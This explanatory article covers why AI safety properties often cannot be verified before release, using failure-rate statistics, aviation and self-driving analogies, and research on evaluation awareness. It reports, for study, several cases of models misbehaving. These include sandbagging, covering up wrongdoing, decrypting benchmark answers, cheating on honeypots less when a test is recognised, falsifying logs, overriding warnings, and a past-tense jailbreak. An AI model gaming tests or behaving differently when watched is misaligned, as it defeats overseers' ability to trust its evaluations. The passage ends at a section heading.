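# Safety properties of AI systems that can only be established after deployment

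## What does it mean to verify a safety property before release?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model before releasing it to the public. They give it test questions, pay people to attack it and watch what it does in simulated jobs. Some safety claims are easy to check this way. For example, testers can check whether a model refuses every request on a fixed list of a thousand by sending them all and counting the refusals. Other claims depend on failures too rare to turn up in a test, on attackers who have not seen the model yet, on long sequences of real actions, or on how months of use affect millions of people. At least part of the evidence for those claims becomes available only after the model is in use.

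A safety property is a claim about how an AI system behaves or what it causes, stated together with the conditions it covers and the rate of failure it allows. A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of a model before its release to the users in question. Deployment means use for real work, whether by the developer's own staff (internal deployment) or by outsiders (external deployment, or release). One kind of evaluation is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks. Another is red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker and search for failures. Developers usually publish the results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports evaluations in seven areas, on subjects ranging from cyberattacks and biological weapons to conversations with users at risk of suicide. Anthropic ran most of these evaluations, and outside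 evaluators ran the rest.

### Capability and propensity

An evaluation can measure what a model is able to do or what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes its definition of capability from philosophers: a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A system may have a capability without showing it in a test, so a poor score may only mean that the testers prompted it badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with over 100 expert contributors, points out that results depend heavily on the exact prompts and examples. That makes it hard to show with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

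A propensity is a systematic tendency: to flatter, to stereotype, to take risks, to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, worked out a mathematical model of such tendencies, and it shows neatly how the two notions differ. The usual model of a capability is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how steep the curve is, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves:

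P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. Too little or too much of the tendency now causes failure. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance is worth the most on average ($15), but a reckless chooser takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes the certain $10. If u goes to infinity, the second curve drops out and the model reduces to the ordinary capability model.

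The researchers used prompts to strengthen and weaken four tendencies in models from six families. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone. The result is promising, but the tendencies included a preference for red over blue, which is quite different from sabotage or deceit.

A model's safety depends on the combination of its propensities, its capabilities and how people use it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, reports that the model looked less risky than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on every test that isolated propensities. Anthropic nevertheless judged the overall risk from misaligned behaviour to be higher than before (though still very low), because a more capable model does more damage on the rare occasions when it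 misbehaves, and because people give it more to do.

### From "the model is safe" to claims that can fail a test

Nobody can test the claim "the model is safe", because no observation would clearly count against it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, gives an example of a testable claim, that a driving model's forecasts of where pedestrians will be "are calibrated over three seconds on held-out urban routes". This claim specifies a quantity, a time span and a place. However, accurate forecasts don't establish that the car keeps its distance from pedestrians or how often it will crash.

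A developer can break "the model is safe" into narrower claims in the same way. For capability, the claim might be that the model, without its safeguards and with ten attempts at each task, completes fewer than 5% of a named set of network-intrusion exercises. For propensity, it might be that the model, working as a coding agent with the permissions engineers normally grant, bypasses a permission block in fewer than one task in 10,000. For misuse resistance (how well a model and its safeguards withstand people who try to use it for harm), it might be that ten paid attackers with 40 hours each get no complete answer to any of 50 forbidden questions. The figures are invented, but a test could refute any of these claims. Even together, they would be far from establishing that the model is safe, because they don't cover its effects on lonely teenagers or elections, or what an attacker could do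 with a year instead of 40 hours.

The tolerated failure rate matters because even a low rate can produce many failures when a system is heavily used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) approximates the expected number of failures as the number of uses times the probability of failure per use, assuming uses are independent. At one failure per million, a service with 100 million conversations a day should expect 100 failures a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a failure is a rude reply or advice to take a lethal dose. The definition of failure matters as much as the rate. In the same paper, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time and Google's Gemma almost never did, but Gemma failed to refuse more often (14.1%), so which model is worse depends on whether failure means producing gibberish or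 failing to refuse.

In other engineering fields, safety standards call for engineers to define the operating environment, likely users, safety goals and criteria for acceptable risk before they start any analysis (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). This is hard to do for general-purpose AI because its uses are so open-ended, and most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. There is also little agreement on the safety goals. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) observes that much safety research relies on the principle that we know unsafe behaviour when we see it. It cites the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists found the tool unfair to Black defendants because of unequal false-positive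 rates. Its maker defended it using a different definition of fairness, so more data would not have settled the dispute.

### Proof, statistical evidence and forecast

Even a well-stated claim can rest on different kinds of support. A proof covers every case within its assumptions. For instance, an engineer may be able to prove that a small program that controls file access never opens a certain folder, whatever an AI agent requests. No comparable proof exists for the behaviour of a large model. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds.

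Statistical evidence puts a bound on a failure rate under the conditions of the test. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for automated AI evaluation, reports a trial with nothing to detect, in which the evaluator wrongly let through none of 20 components. If its true error rate were p, the chance of no errors in 20 cases would be (1 − p)^20, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 13.9%. The trial therefore excludes, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 13.9%. This result met the 20% tolerance fixed in advance, but it would have failed a 10% tolerance.

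A forecast applies a test result to uses that have not happened yet. It assumes that future use will resemble the test in the ways that matter, which the test itself can't establish. The bound of 13.9%, for example, is not guaranteed to hold for kinds of components that were absent from the trial. Most release decisions involve a forecast of this sort, because developers care more about future users than about the test set. Some developers write their reasoning down as a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. This makes the assumption easier to challenge but does not prove it.

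### "Before deployment" is more than one moment

Developers pre-train a model on large amounts of text and other data, shape its behaviour in post-training, and then combine it with filters, tools and an interface. They test "snapshots" of the model along the way, including versions without safeguards, so each result applies to one version in one configuration. For example, Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users, are the same trained model with different safeguards.

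Real use begins well before the public launch. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, report that companies first use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months; for GPT-4 it was roughly six months. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that some models are never released outside the company. Internal deployment also continues after release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects definitions that cover only models exclusive to their developer, because a publicly available model may also do privileged work inside the company, such as training its successors or maintaining core infrastructure.

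Mythos Preview went through these stages in public view. Anthropic's staff had it from 24 February 2026. On 7 April the company announced access for a small set of partners who maintain important software, and it decided against general release. A test in March therefore came before deployment for the partners but after it for the engineers already working with the model. Anthropic later offered another model to trusted partners as Mythos 5 and to everyone else, with extra safeguards, as Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 hands riskier requests to a weaker model.

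The earliest of these thresholds, internal use, may get the least scrutiny. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which had little outside information to draw on, warned that companies may not test internal systems as systematically as released ones and so may find problems only after failures. In this case, Anthropic did test first, keeping the model out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen assessments, one of which replayed a week of real coding prompts. The staff found no sign of coherent hidden goals, and Anthropic went ahead with internal use.

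The most concerning behaviours appeared after the check, during monitored internal use. Anthropic later explained why the check had missed them. Its automated tester had trouble simulating very long sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were so rare that finding them required a great many transcripts. A small test group could not reproduce the variety of work across the company, and a one-day limit drew attention to blatant failures.

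### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the real world. They apply the term to both capabilities and propensities, and trace the gap to three weaknesses.

Many benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to measure. A model can use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, or may have seen the questions in training. It can also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

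Good benchmark scores also don't guarantee good behaviour. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

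Finally, testers cannot think of everything. Simply putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round some models' safety training.

This evidence is more varied than the single name suggests. Standard tests missed the problems with the warm models and the past-tense trick, but researchers found both with different tests, so they count against particular benchmarks more than against testing itself. The medical study does come from real use. All of this evidence dates from before December 2025 and concerns older models. The Mythos Preview episode is newer and more relevant, because the developer looked for misbehaviour, cleared the model, and then saw it misbehave in use.

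### Four reasons why a property may be unverified

A missing result can mean that verification was impossible in principle, because some facts do not exist before release. Vadlamani and colleagues note that people change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs and find uses its makers never intended. The effects of a year of general availability on a population cannot be measured until the year has passed. A trial can only inform a forecast of those effects.

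The test may also cost too much. In monitoring Mythos Preview, Anthropic found clear cover-ups of wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, and none by the final version. The pre-release assessment used tens or hundreds of thousands of purpose-made transcripts. At a rate of one in a million, 100,000 transcripts have only about a 10% chance of containing any case. Spending more on transcripts would improve the odds, up to a point.

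Some tests would cause harm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of dangerous capabilities that evaluators could check only by having the model carry out parts of weapons development. Developers use substitute tests instead, which provide weaker evidence. For example, running an influence campaign against real voters would be more informative than simulating one, but it would be indefensible. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range of concern on a test of running influence campaigns, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

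Sometimes nobody has built the necessary test. Vadlamani and colleagues say there are no good benchmarks for how people interpret and rely on AI advice, although this is one of six categories of monitoring listed by NIST, the US standards institute. Propensity tests are also new, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, which is meant to support future research, appeared only in October 2026. Developers can close this kind of gap by building new tests. After the surprise with Mythos Preview, Anthropic added evaluations aimed at the behaviour it had missed, but it acknowledged that a full evaluation outside real deployment remains difficult.

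It's worth asking which reason applies whenever a developer says that a property "could not be tested", since only the first is permanent. Five obstacles give rise to these reasons again and again:

- Rarity: a failure can be too infrequent to show up in any affordable number of tests and still happen daily in a large service.
- Differences between tests and use: real tasks and users differ from test ones, and a model may recognise that it is in a test (evaluation awareness) and behave differently.
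- Adaptive attackers: people who want to misuse a model study its defences and change their methods until something works.
- Long chains of action: an agent that takes hundreds of steps with real tools can reach situations that no tester set up.
- Effects of scale and time: some harms, such as dependence on a chatbot or the spread of one error through many organisations, build up only across many users and months.

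## How much can testing show about rare failures?

Suppose a developer sends a new model a million test messages and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives the highest plausible rate.

### The rule of three

In the trial of 20 components described earlier, the 95% bound was the failure rate p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. For n independent tests, the same condition is

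(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. For the 20 components, the rule gives 15% instead of the exact 13.9%. The approximation is good with more than about 30 tests.

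A model that passes a million tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 3 in a million. If it then handles, say, a billion messages a day, it could fail up to 3,000 times a day. The real number may well be zero, but the tests can't distinguish zero from 3,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million uses has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in the million tests, but it would occur about 100 times a day in deployment.

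| Tests with no failure | Highest plausible rate (95%) | Failures a day at that rate | Chance of having caught a 1-in-10-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 | over 99.9% |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 | over 99.9% |

The last row amounts to three full days of the service's traffic, all of which someone would have to generate and grade before release.

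The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. Medical researchers use it for rare side effects of drugs, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling medical studies, advises checking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. In AI testing, another model often checks for failures. If that model catches only half of them, the bound doubles, to 6 in a million after a million tests with no detected failures.

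### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. Civil aviation standards commonly require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have roughly a 10% chance of one such failure over its 30-year life. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that a program meets such a requirement.

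They took an observer with no prior opinion about a program, who watches it run for t₀ hours without failure. For this observer, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 clean hours, there are even odds of another 1,000, and an observer must see a billion clean hours to have even odds of a billion more. Someone who starts out confident in the program needs less testing, but most of their final confidence was then there at the start and needs its own justification. A good record with earlier products doesn't help much. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) for another success, so ten successes out of ten still leave a 1-in-12 chance that the next product falls short.

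Finding and fixing bugs has diminishing returns too. In test data from a military-style command and control system, the mean time to failure reached 289 units after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 units after 74,364. Nearly 12 times as much testing increased the mean time to failure less than fourfold. Testers find and fix the frequent faults first, and those that remain take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

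*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) calculates how long the tests would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel until one failed would still take 114 years.

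Language models can be tested faster than aircraft, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and does not have to wait for events to unfold in real time. Butler and Finelli considered a similar case, a system that normally receives one input a month but can be tested at ten inputs a second, and calculated that testing it would take only 16 days. But they pointed out that someone has to decide whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. The main obstacle to testing a chatbot is therefore the work of writing realistic tests and grading the answers, rather than the waiting time that limits tests of aircraft.

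Cars are in between. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, started from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance that the study detects the difference, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

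The rates of more frequent events are much easier to bound. With the same fleet, two months without a reported injury could bound the rate of reported injuries, and one month without a reported crash could bound the rate of reported crashes. So a test programme can establish a good deal about ordinary crashes but almost nothing about deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale, and recommended pilot studies and rules designed to change as evidence comes in.

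One objection is that nobody judges a car by its test miles alone. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers from a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues, argues that developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road. Test driving should therefore be judged by how much it adds to the confidence those precautions justify. This is fair, but the same researcher found that strong claims remain hard to prove, because the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. Relying on earlier precautions helps least where engineers understand the system least, which is a problem for language models.

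### What goes wrong for language models

These calculations assume that tests are independent, that the system stays the same, and that the test inputs resemble real ones. All three are questionable for language models.

A million tests might consist of 1,000 prompts sent 1,000 times each. If failure depends mainly on the prompt, the tester has effectively run 1,000 tests, and the bound is 3 in 1,000. Sending each prompt only once can miss rare failures on that prompt, because a model chooses its words partly at random and may refuse a request 9,999 times before complying. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in small open models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, worded without tricks, when each was sent once with the randomness turned off. It gave at least one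 harmful answer to 74% of them when each was sent 10,000 times with the randomness on.

Wording mattered at least as much. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but for one rephrasing the estimate was 19%. A safe result on one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely when a user words the question differently.

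Developers also rely on independence when they stack safeguards. If a model complies with one harmful request in 1,000 and a separate filter misses one in 1,000, the combined failure rate is one in a million only if the two failures are unrelated. Butler and Finelli examined the same assumption in aircraft software, where engineers had hoped that separately written programs would fail on different inputs. In the best-known experiment, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. Ordinary testing can easily miss these joint failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a year of tests would probably show none, and engineers who assumed independence would calculate a failure rate over 300 times too low.

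An AI system does not stay the same after testing, because developers keep updating models, filters and the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failures. Strictly, the count of clean tests goes back to zero after every change. In practice, developers carry over some confidence from the old version because the new one is similar, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

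Representative inputs are probably the hardest to get. Even for conventional software, nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another, and a general chatbot's environment is whatever people type. Deployment simulation (running the new model on earlier real conversations) is more representative than invented prompts, but it cannot include new uses that the model makes possible. It is also subject to the rule of three, like any other direct count.

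### Getting more out of each test

The rule of three applies to tests drawn at random from ordinary use, and testers can do better by concentrating on the places where failures are likely. The simplest way is stratified sampling, in which they divide messages into groups and test the risky groups more heavily. Suppose 1% of messages concern medication and a certain failure can happen only there. A million tests on medication messages without a failure bound the rate in that group at 3 in a million, and the rate over all messages at 3 in 100 million. That overall bound is a hundred times tighter than a million random tests would give, but it holds only if the testers know the group's share of messages and the failure can't happen anywhere else.

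Importance sampling does something similar with the model's answers. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe copy of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which pushed it towards harmful answers. They sampled answers from the unsafe copy and then corrected for the fact that it misbehaves too often:

estimated risk = average of [h(x) × P(x) / Q(x)]

Here x is an answer, h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the probability that the original model would give that answer, and Q(x) is the probability that the unsafe copy would. Suppose the original answers harmfully once in 10,000 times and the copy once in 10. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 will be harmful. If each is 1,000 times less likely under the original, each counts as 1/1,000, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers directly from the original would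 most likely have produced no harmful ones.

On the harmful requests, and on milder problems such as flattery and made-up facts, the method's estimates matched direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Closing the gap between a test set and a large service would take a much larger reduction, by a factor of a thousand or more. The direct counts used 10,000 samples per request, so they could not confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. The paper's smallest figures, including one of 5 in a trillion, therefore rest on the method alone. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. The experiments covered single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering, which is very different from how current agents work.

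*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour in steps, without access to the model's internals. Its method, RARETRAP, sends the model a set of prompts, keeps the fraction that produced the most extreme responses, generates variations on those, and repeats. The probability of the final behaviour is the product of the probabilities of the steps. If each step keeps the top tenth, six steps reach a one-in-a-million event, though no step has to find anything rarer than one in ten.

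They tested it on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. The method suits answer length well because there is always a slightly longer answer to aim for, but the intermediate steps towards sabotage are less clear. The prompts were also artificial strings of tokens generated by a mathematical rule, and the estimates changed substantially with the rule. The researchers describe their figures as controlled reference measures and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

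### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The most ambitious reply is to extrapolate from the tests to failures that have not happened yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Their method uses the information in failed attempts. A prompt that the model refuses may have a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding or a one-in-a-hundred chance. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p, and they found that the highest values of p in a sample of prompts grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger.

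To see the pattern, they convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for the highest scores

log(fraction of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. They then set the fraction to 1/n to get the expected score of the worst of n prompts, and convert that score back to a probability. In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 succeeds once in 10⁶ tries and the worst in 1,000 once in 10⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts the same proportional drop for each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should therefore succeed about once in 460 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. The developer can forecast a serious problem this way without having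 seen any harmful answers.

To check such forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. With Claude models from 2024, they used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts also worked reasonably well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model may choose differently when it is free to act.

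Accuracy to within a factor of ten is impressive for an event that nobody has observed, but an error of that size could mean ten disasters instead of one. Most of the misuse experiments also measured the probability of only one fixed harmful sentence, because measuring all harmful answers would have taken too much computation. A year later, Angell and colleagues made better measurements and used those from 30% of their rephrased requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but they had split the requests at random, so most of the "unseen" requests closely resembled ones already measured.

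The forecasts depend on future prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt to the model or bring new kinds of task. Their ten data points may also miss the part of the tail that matters, just as ten years of river levels may include no flood from a melting glacier. They also never checked a forecast across more than three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion messages takes six. They expect the line to continue because the extra distance looks small on a logarithmic plot. Butler and Finelli would have objected to this step. They saw little reason to believe that a model accurate at moderate failure rates stays accurate at very low ones, and no experiment of feasible length could settle the question. For now, these forecasts are good evidence that a risk deserves attention but weak evidence that it is absent.

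### Exposure from real use

Deployment provides the volume of inputs that testers lack, and those inputs are real by definition. The illustrative service with a billion messages a day handles a million of them in under two minutes. Within three days it has handled enough messages to support a bound of one failure in a billion, if somebody is checking the answers. Littlewood and Strigini thought that even if engineers did build a program with an extremely low failure rate, they would not know it until after a very great deal of operational use.

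Measuring a failure rate by waiting for failures is acceptable when they are minor. It isn't acceptable when the failure is producing a working recipe for a pathogen, because the first observed failure would be the catastrophe that the evidence was supposed to prevent. A record without catastrophes would also take too long to build. To show with 95% confidence that a service causes such a catastrophe less than once a century, its operator would need about 300 years without one. After one year without a catastrophe, an observer who started with no information about the rate could give only even odds of a second year without one.

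Some of the forecasting methods could help, since they don't need to observe the failure itself. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live requests, which would show a developer how close the model is to giving a harmful answer while it is still refusing. The older remedy is to design the system so that safety never depends on one complex program having a tiny failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let engineers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had performed in tests. Any protection beyond that had to come from separate safety systems.

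## How well do tests predict a model's behaviour in ordinary use?

Test results carry over to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. One reason it might not is that current models can often tell when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Models sometimes behave better in tests than in ordinary use, but some recent experiments found the reverse.

### Recognising a test

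Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how easily OpenAI's GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use. They gave complete GPT-5.2 transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test. They also had monitors read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. One monitor looked for remarks about being in an alignment test (a test of whether the model does what its developers intend). Another looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the task.

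| Source of transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

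Two private OpenAI tests gave similar detection rates, both at least 98.9%. Tests were recognisable mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to write a file called solution.py. About one real conversation in 19 was mistaken for a test, mostly when people were casually trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A model that changed its behaviour whenever it classified a conversation as a test would also change it in those conversations.

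These detection rates show that the tests can be recognised as tests. They don't show that GPT-5.2 recognised them while working, because the detector was given the whole transcript and asked a direct question. They also don't show that noticing made a difference. A competition problem has the same answer whether or not the model knows its source, and GPT-5.2 rarely mentioned grading when it solved one. The alignment tests are more worrying because GPT-5.2 brought up grading or oversight in most of those runs, and the researchers' monitors judged more often than in simulated real use that such thoughts had affected its decisions.

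### Is awareness growing?

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study OpenAI published in March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya traced where this reasoning comes from. They examined the part of training in which an earlier model, o3, learned to solve hard problems by trial and reward. During that training, the share of alignment-test runs in which o3 mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks concerned alignment. The researchers expect strong models to keep learning to work out what a grader wants, because doing so helps with almost any graded task. However, o3's rate of misbehaviour in the same tests rose and fell with no clear overall change.

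Recent reports on how often models recognise tests seem to conflict. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its models get better at detecting tests with every generation, according to Gonzales (2026) in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*. Stronger models more readily notice inconsistent replies from tools, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke them, so an environment that convinced one generation may not convince the next. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026),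 published on 3 December, describes the company's three main sources of evidence: fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke misbehaviour.

Apollo's figure counts only what a model writes down, so it can fall even as the model gets better at detecting tests. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, which tempts a model to falsify a log, o3's later training cut metagaming from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and falsification from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest or had learned to leave its thoughts about the grader unwritten.

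Anthropic tries to address this by examining a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic published almost nothing on whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. This criticism is fair, since readers can't correct for the effect without knowing its direction.

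### When awareness changes what a model does

Models sometimes plainly change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs of a web research test in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Its score in those runs therefore did not measure its ability to search the web.

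peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports an experiment on cheating. The test was a honeypot, a task with a tempting and obvious shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to spot honeypots rather than to be honest. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it took only a couple of days and tried the added line in a single environment.

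### Worse behaviour in tests than in use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied how OpenAI's agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. All six models they compared had a lower success rate in a safety test than in real situations that called for a comparable decision. According to Gonzales, the test concerned respecting warnings, the real situations came from anonymised logs of the coding tool Codex, and the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

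Gonzales concludes that the models seemed less safe when they knew they were in a test. Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, which varied what the agent was told before the test, suggests a different explanation. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially raised the success rate, and giving it a false description of what was measured substantially lowered the rate. The models with the largest gaps also most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

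A wrong guess about what a test measures could do harm. For example, a coding agent may be warned during a test not to overwrite a file. It will stop if it thinks the test measures caution, but if it thinks the test measures whether it can finish difficult jobs, it may treat the warning as another difficulty to overcome. In real work there is no test to guess about, so the agent is more likely to take the warning at face value. peralice's result also fits this account, because the added line mentioned agent behaviour and so partly revealed what the benchmark measured.

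The experiment shows that beliefs about a test's purpose can change the results, but not that they account for the whole gap. Test designers tend to write hard cases, so the real warnings in the logs may have been easier to respect.

Whatever the cause, a developer can't correct for such a gap by adding a fixed amount to every score. Suppose one model respects warnings in 60% of tests and another in 70%. If the first has a gap of 37 points and the second a gap of 10, their success rates in real use are 97% and 80%, and the test has ranked them the wrong way round. (The test scores are invented, but the gaps are within the range that Hsu and Arnesen found.)

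Tests can be made to resemble ordinary use more closely. In an account of its safeguards for long-running models, OpenAI recommends that tests match the mix and length of real tasks. It also reports that improvements on tests built from real incidents carried over to safer behaviour in deployment. However, developers can build tests of this kind only after the incidents have happened.

### Simulating a deployment

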